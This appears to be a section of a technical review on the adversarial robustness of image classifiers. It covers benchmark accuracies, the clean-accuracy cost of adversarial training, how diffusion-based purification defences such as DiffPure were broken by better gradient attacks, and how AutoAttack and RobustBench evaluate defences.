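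A small study of human vision supports the idea that robust accuracy has a limit below 100%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If they would also have recognised all the images the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their original class clearly, and that 39% of those looked like a different class. Excluding the 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

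Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The result still suggests that an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change what some of these tiny pictures show, so part of the remaining error may not be due to a flaw in the network.

### The best current figures

The scaling study still holds the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, lists its result first, and the newest CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the leaderboard date from 2024.

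| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bunzel ranks a different model, MeanSparse, first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28% robust accuracy, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists it at 73.10%. The difference may arise because RobustBench accepts results from additional attacks and aims to show the lowest known accuracy. The lower figure is safer to use, since any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

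The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and the attack adds another 1,997. An attacker who can try many images and needs only one mistake would have to try about four on average. ImageNet networks do worse even when the attacker has half the L∞ budget, and the best one misclassifies about 40% of the images under attack.

### The cost in clean accuracy

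Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel collected these comparisons for 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench. For about half, he had to use a similar network instead of the same one, so the table also gives the average for exact matches. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

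| Benchmark | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches | Loss of the top ten against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points | 5.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points | 5.70 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points | 21.21 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points | 13.06 points |

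The averages include many older models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best current methods lose on CIFAR-10. Still, the most robust classifier misclassifies 6.32% of clean images, more than twelve times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is inherent. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can do well on both. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches after every interval of length ε. The perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker who can change the input by up to ε can always move it into a neighbouring interval, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an ordinary and robust error of 50% each.

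*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the usual definition of robust error, which compares the prediction for the perturbed input with the label of the original, even if the perturbation has changed the correct answer. In the example with intervals, the perfect classifier labels every perturbed input correctly but still has nonzero robust error under this definition. Its robust error would be zero if the definition used the correct label of the perturbed input.

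The new definition removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in the artificial example, but not in practice. The paper's largest CIFAR-10 network has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench. A network of the same design that another team had trained with generated data has 88.54% and 64.20%, so the new definition mostly exchanged some robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

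Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Training with extra unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy well above the TRADES figures, even with a shallower network. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. The loss therefore varies by dataset, and better training can reduce it, but nobody has yet eliminated it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Another approach, MixedNUTS, mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier. It has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record holder's, but its robust accuracy is four points lower.

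### Training time and robust overfitting

Each step of PGD needs its own pass through the network. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the usual ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Much of the time adversarial training originally took came from the training setup rather than the attack. Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 training code took about 83 hours on the hardware Wong and colleagues used. With a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a better learning-rate schedule, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM from a random start cut this to just over six minutes.

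"Free" adversarial training instead saves time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeating this several times on the same batch. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it took 52 hours and reached 60.42% accuracy on clean images and 31.08% under PGD. FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 55.45% on clean images and 30.18% under PGD.

Long training can also reduce robustness gradually. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this also happens with PGD training. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and showed that stopping PGD training at the right time works about as well as TRADES. On RobustBench, their network has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, both slightly higher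 than the TRADES network's, though it is twice as wide.

Generated data reduces overfitting because a network can't easily memorise images that it sees only once. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the network each image once in nearly all the runs they based their formulas on. They still found that networks overfitted sooner when the generated images were less realistic.

### Other budgets and distances

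A network trained for one budget does at least as well under smaller ones, as Mądry and colleagues confirmed, but its accuracy can fall quickly under larger ones. Their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3. Training for a larger budget helps only up to a point. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* trained small CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD at four budgets. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

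Attackers can also get around adversarial training by using a different distance measure. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single input value by 0.5, about 16 times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Training only under the L∞ budget never includes such a large change. Athalye and colleagues listed this among the main limits of PGD training, citing earlier work by Sharma and Chen.

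The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed to be an exception, with good accuracy even at an L2 distance of 4.5. But they tested this only with PGD, and noted that perturbations of that size could confuse people, so the accuracy may be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the robustness of the network.

Protection against natural changes is uneven as well. In a RobustBench demonstration with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained for L∞ robustness classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

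### Training against several norms at once

The min-max objective can be extended to several distances by letting the attacker use any perturbation that fits at least one budget, such as an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. In *Adversarial training and robustness for multiple perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh studied two ways to train against such an attacker. Both run a separate attack for each distance on every training image. One then trains only on the resulting example with the highest loss, and the other trains on all of them.

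Suppose the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks on an image produce losses of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. One method trains only on the example with the highest loss, here the L∞ one, and the other trains on the average of the three losses, 0.77. Training on the highest loss matches the attacker's best choice, but the image may do nothing to help the network resist the other two attacks. Both methods run all three attacks, which takes about three times as long as running one.

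In *Adversarial robustness against the union of multiple perturbation models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter merged the attacks into one. At each step, the combined attack tries a move suited to each distance and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

A network trained this way has to meet a stricter standard, because an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If robust accuracy is 50% under L∞, 65% under L2 and 55% under L1, the combined figure can't exceed 50%, and it will be lower if the L2 or L1 attack succeeds on any image that withstands the L∞ attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents software for automated robustness tests, applies L∞, L2 and L1 attacks to ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and argues that tests under a single distance miss the models' worst failures.

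## Later defences that clean the image or combine several versions of it

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, and it requires retraining the classifier. Purification is meant to avoid both problems by using a separate model to clean each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and MagNet's reformer all worked this way, and adaptive attacks removed most of their claimed robustness. Researchers revived the idea in 2022 with diffusion models, which imitate natural images much better than the earlier generators did.

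### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, called their method DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image. A number t* between 0 and 1 sets the amount.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noisy image is

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

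where n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses a t* of 0.1 for L∞ attacks. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, a scale on which a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06. The noise is thus about five times as strong as the largest change the attacker can make.

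The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but not so strong that the object itself disappears, because the diffusion model may then fill in something else. In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

Nie and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first shows that clean and adversarial images become statistically more alike as more noise is added to both, but it doesn't specify how much noise is enough. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is lowest when t* is zero, meaning no purification, so the theorem describes the harm noise can do but doesn't prove a benefit.

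The claimed results, measured with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset, were better than those of most adversarially trained networks of the time.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% |
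| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% |

DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks it was not prepared for. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.0% accuracy under L∞, 70.9% under an L2 budget of 1, and 55.0% under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly. A network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% in the same three tests.

### Why the gradients are hard to compute

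On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps, and each one runs a large neural network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the internal values of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over the long chain of steps, and fresh randomness in every run. EOT can handle the randomness, but it requires computing a gradient for each of several runs.

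Attackers have used four ways around the memory problem:

- BPDA, with the identity function as its substitute, needs no gradient through the purifier.
- The adjoint method solves a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, perhaps 10 instead of 100. Ordinary backpropagation can handle this shorter chain.
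- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it. If the code is right, the gradient is exact.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method with EOT. When they removed the noise with a deterministic version of the diffusion process, clean accuracy was 90.79% but robust accuracy was only 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence, but the result should have raised doubts, because randomness could equally have weakened the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also raises this concern about gradient masking.

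### What better gradients did

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested the surrogate process on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 steps of PGD and 20 random runs per gradient. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, a variant that steers each denoising step towards the incoming image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

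BPDA had worked well against PixelDefend but was weak against DiffPure, which kept 81.45% accuracy under it. DiffPure adds a lot of noise to the image and then rebuilds it, so the identity function is probably too poor an approximation of the purifier to give useful gradients. AutoAttack also did badly, leaving DiffPure at 63.60% accuracy even with surrogate gradients, and Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT instead.

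DiffPure's L2 claim held up much better. At a budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy against PGD with EOT, slightly more than the original paper had reported.

*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using gradients computed through DiffPure's full purification process with many random runs. This attack reduced its L∞ accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and a claimed 71.29%.

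Exact gradients are easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in the checkpointing code used in earlier attacks. Rounding could make some of this code evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different timesteps on the forward and backward passes. On a test image with DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. Code for attacking GDMP had ignored the steering, through which the input image affects every step.

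They corrected these faults and attacked both defences for only ten steps. They kept the old scoring method, which purifies the finished adversarial example once and checks the label, to isolate the effect of the gradients. The table compares their results with published results for the same classifier, a WideResNet-28-10.

| Gradients | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| None through the purifier (attack ignores the defence) | not reported | 90.06% |
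| BPDA | not listed | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | not reported |
| An earlier checkpointing attack | 62.11% | not reported |
| Surrogate process | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | not reported |
| Corrected exact gradients | 48.05% | 19.53% |

Poor gradients therefore account for more than 20 points of DiffPure's claimed accuracy and about 70 of GDMP's. Against DiffPure, the attack with exact gradients did no better than the attack with the surrogate process, though the exact-gradient attack used far fewer steps. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, so sampling alone gives each of their figures a standard error of up to three points.

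Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why purification fails. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with its gradients can steer it towards an output that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes this as changing the model's weights, although in practice only the images passing through the model change.

### One random run or several

A random purifier may give the same image different labels on different runs. Scoring one run per image gives a fair estimate of accuracy per query, provided there are enough images, but it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again. If the purifier fails on 10% of runs for an image, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A login system can limit this risk by blocking someone after a few failed attempts, but a spam filter usually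 can't.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore purified each image ten times. They reported the average accuracy over the ten runs and the share of images labelled correctly in all ten.

DiffHammer also changes EOT, which averages gradients over random runs. Some runs may share a weakness while others need a different perturbation, so averaging their gradients can cancel out the useful direction. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it passes the weighted average back through one representative run instead of all ten. The table gives results for 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a WideResNet-70-16.

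| Defence | Attack | Average over ten runs | Correct in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| GDMP | None | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| GDMP | PGD with EOT | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 41.64% | 27.54% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of the images at least once in ten runs. Some of the fall in the strict figure therefore comes from errors that would also appear if the unaltered images were submitted repeatedly.

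Kassis and colleagues repeated the strict test with their corrected gradients. A standard attack with EOT then left 17.19% for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP. (Their own comparison swaps the two earlier PGD figures, 31.05% and 36.91%.) They also varied the number of runs while keeping the attack nearly the same:

| Runs per image | DiffPure, all runs correct | DiffPure, majority correct | GDMP, all runs correct | GDMP, majority correct |
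|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Increasing the number of runs from one to ten halves DiffPure's strict accuracy but barely affects GDMP's, which attacks with good gradients had already defeated. These accuracy figures are lower than ten resubmissions of one image would give, because the attack checks new runs at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success. With ten runs per step, it can test the defence up to a thousand times per image.

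Kassis and colleagues propose purifying an image many times and taking the most common label, and the majority columns show the results. This helps, but 128 runs took about 27 seconds on a high-end chip.

The two teams disagree about whether DiffHammer's weighting is useful. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code mixed up two step sizes, which damaged its gradients and those of the attacks it was compared with. After they fixed this, the weighting made no real difference to DiffPure's majority accuracy and left GDMP's higher, at 25.39% compared with 16.80% under the standard attack. But DiffHammer did better on DiffPure's strict score, reducing it to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% under the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but a gap of 18 images out of 256 is larger than chance would usually produce.

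### How much robustness survives

DiffPure keeps roughly 40% to 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 8/255 if the score is an average or a majority vote. That is about as good as the PGD-trained network of 2017 and far below the current record of 73.71%. An ordinary classifier has no robustness at this budget, so the purifier does add some. The losses are smaller under L2. At a budget of 0.5, the DiffHammer attack reduced average accuracy to 74.49%, though only 41.41% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

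Wang and colleagues found that adding purification to an adversarially trained network mostly made it less robust, whereas Nie and colleagues reported an improvement. The TRADES network has 53.1% robust accuracy alone. With DiffPure in front of it, the strongest attack reduced that to an average of 49.27%. A more robust network fell from 60.0% to 51.75%.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates an image from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the generation. It reported 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but earlier attacks had computed no useful gradient through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote and 2.73% if all 128 runs had to be correct.

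Kassis and colleagues also weakened the argument that purification protects against unforeseen attacks. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the noise added during purification doesn't hide. Under this attack, DiffPure with a majority vote kept 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The attack limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed by a neural network, instead of an Lp distance, so the result doesn't refute any Lp claim.

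*TARO* (2026), a newer purifier, reports 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this smooth attack, while a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%. The figure comes from the paper that proposes the defence, and the history of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion is a good reason to wait for an outside test. Researchers also still propose simpler filters. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs* argues that random noise and an edge-preserving blur work by different mechanisms, so combining them gives more robustness than the sum of their separate effects.

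### Sabre

Faulty attack code can make a simple filter look robust too. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) filters an image by frequency, adapting the filter to the image, and then reconstructs it. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies fine detail, so such a filter can remove faint pixel-level patterns while keeping the object. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper.

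Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%.

Diallo and Patras responded by modifying the defence and adding a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version, which also took a one-line change to fix. The added component could not support the published result in any case, because that result was for a defence without it.

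### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make the classifier itself compare several views of an image. Their defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise to each small copy, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again. The code also makes random changes to contrast, colour and position. The network receives all the copies stacked together.

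The defence then takes predictions from several intermediate layers as well as the end of the network, on the theory that a perturbation that fools one layer may not fool the others. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It shifts each layer's logits so that the largest is zero, then shifts each class's logits so that the largest across layers is zero, and takes the median across layers for each class.

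Suppose three layers give a cat and a dog logits of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 30), and an attacker caused the last pair. A plain average gives 3 for the cat and 12 for the dog. CrossMax first turns the pairs into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−30, 0). The second shift changes nothing, and the medians are 0 for the cat and −1 for the dog, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the result.

The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-100, 48% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, would still exceed the best figure on RobustBench, 42.66%. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which found the spiky loss surface described earlier, attributed much of this apparent robustness to gradient masking. The median probably contributes to the masking, because each class's score depends on only a few logits and fresh noise can change which ones. Adaptive attacks cut accuracy from 48% to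 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

An earlier version of the re-test, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, used perturbations ten times too large. The figures of 14% and 11% come from the corrected version.

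## How robustness is measured, and whether attacks can be automated

Weak gradients and coding errors inflated the published robustness of DiffPure and Sabre, and other researchers discovered the mistakes only when they attacked the defences again. Better scoring, checklists and standard sets of attacks are meant to catch such mistakes earlier.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

When an evaluation uses several attacks, an image should count as correct only if it survives all of them. Suppose a classifier labels five unaltered images correctly and two attacks then try to change each label:

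| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 60% |
| Attack B | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 80% |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 40% |

Suppose a model classifies five test images correctly, attack A fools it on two of them, and attack B fools it on one of the other three. An attacker can try both attacks on each image, so the robust accuracy is 40%. A paper that listed the two attacks separately would give 60% as its lowest figure.

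*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) notes that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to accuracy under all the attacks combined. It still recommends scoring each image separately against the full set of attacks, partly to avoid muddled comparisons in which one defence looks better under one attack and a second looks better under another.

### The 2019 checklist

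The same guide contains a long checklist of common mistakes. Each item is there because Carlini and colleagues knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw. Besides the warning signs of masked gradients, they recommend these checks:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries.
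- Remove the defence and attack what is left. If the network still looks robust, something unrelated to the defence is blocking the attack.
- Try any newly invented attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.
- Include at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the final label.
- Compare the new defence with the corrected accuracy of older ones, not with the figures their papers claimed.
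- Release the code and the trained network. The team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues' checklist begins with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They expected some useless defences to pass every check, and pointed out that PGD training, one of the strongest defences, does not pass them all. They also counted only one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones, so most claims never faced an independent attack.

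### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could misjudge their defences. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence, and built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, giving each attack only the images that survived the earlier ones. The final score is the joint accuracy, which is the share of images the model classifies correctly under all four attacks.

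The first two attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In ordinary PGD the researcher picks one step size for the whole run, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look strong. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if either of these is true:

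1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
2. The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check either.

For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the attack halves the step size to 8/255. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the whole allowed region, and the small later ones refine the best point. Each update combines 75% of the new PGD move with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the attack from changing direction too abruptly.

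One of the Auto-PGD attacks raises the ordinary cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

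Now suppose the network multiplies all its logits by 100, as a distilled network roughly does. The labels stay the same, and so does the DLR loss, because −(500 − 300)/(500 − 0) is still −0.4. But the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The Carlini–Wagner loss keeps a usable gradient in this case, but its value changes from −2 to −200, so extreme scaling could in principle disrupt an attack that uses it.

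AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The targeted form replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. If z₍₃₎ were kept, an attack on the third-ranked class would start with a loss of exactly −1 and a gradient of zero.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, and stops after 5,000 queries.

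### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that make no random choices. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which came from 200 steps of PGD with 180 restarts.

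The table shows the accuracy of four of the networks under each attack run alone. The perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for the others.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
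| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first two networks, the joint score is barely lower than that of the best single attack. The benefit of using several attacks is clearer on the last network, where FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did better than every gradient attack.

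The DLR attack was the most dependable. It lowered the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks by itself, and was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack. The cross-entropy attack could fail badly, as on one CIFAR-10 network where it left an accuracy of 89.48% and the DLR attack reduced accuracy to zero.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, the most successful ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

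Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make the network classify the input correctly again. Accuracy fell below the published figure for all nine networks, and by more than 10 points for seven. But the nine come from only three papers, and AutoAttack later did poorly against DiffPure, so these results don't establish AutoAttack as a reliable test of random defences. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence.

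### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only classifiers for which they expect that test to work, so an entry must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general. An attacker can get around zero gradients with BPDA, but has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence, which no standard test can do.
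- It must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Averaging over random runs may not be enough to attack a random defence. Robust accuracy also has a different meaning when the label can change between runs, as the tests of DiffPure with one run and with ten showed.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop can be very hard or expensive. Defense-GAN breaks this rule.

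Each entry on the RobustBench leaderboard also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the RobustBench team, which runs AutoAttack itself. The team may temporarily list a network without this check, but marks the result as unverified.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that RobustBench's rules may bias its leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. They also accept that randomness can improve robustness. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence against it, but its developers need another way to show that the attacks they tested it with were strong enough.

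AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack left this defence with 18.50% accuracy, 30 restarts of Square Attack left 7.40%, and the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it left almost none. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

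### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's or FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation it can find that makes the model misclassify each image, so one run gives the accuracy at every budget. If four images need perturbations of size 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1.0.

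Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this idea to build an alternative to AutoAttack for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD, and used a simple algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) among them. At each stage, the algorithm gave more queries to the attack that would improve the joint result most per extra query. They chose the mixture using 17 robust networks and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images each.

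The table shows how many of the 13 test networks the mixture attacked at least as well as AutoAttack. The mixture used 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 at the standard budgets.

| Distance | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget | Average change in accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
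| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is therefore still slightly better at the L∞ budgets that most papers report. The whole-curve comparison is also partly estimated, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the results.

Their stronger argument is that the ranking of networks depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places as the budget changed. Under L∞, the network with the best curve overall ranked third at 8/255. Its robustness was also mostly limited to L∞. It kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 but 7.8% under an L1 budget of 12.

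The mixture cannot yet replace AutoAttack for testing an unfamiliar defence. It contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it will misjudge defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, as a safeguard against this.

### Can a program design an adaptive attack?

Once someone has chosen a loss and a way to compute gradients, the rest of an attack is already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break these defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. This is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks mostly depend on human ingenuity. It is still an open question whether a program can also choose the right loss and gradient method for a new defence.

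Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence was that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. This is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack, including AutoAttack, but it doesn't rule out a program that chooses a different strategy for each defence. Yao and colleagues built such a program in 2021. It searches through combinations of known attack components, so it can find a new combination, but people must still supply the components.

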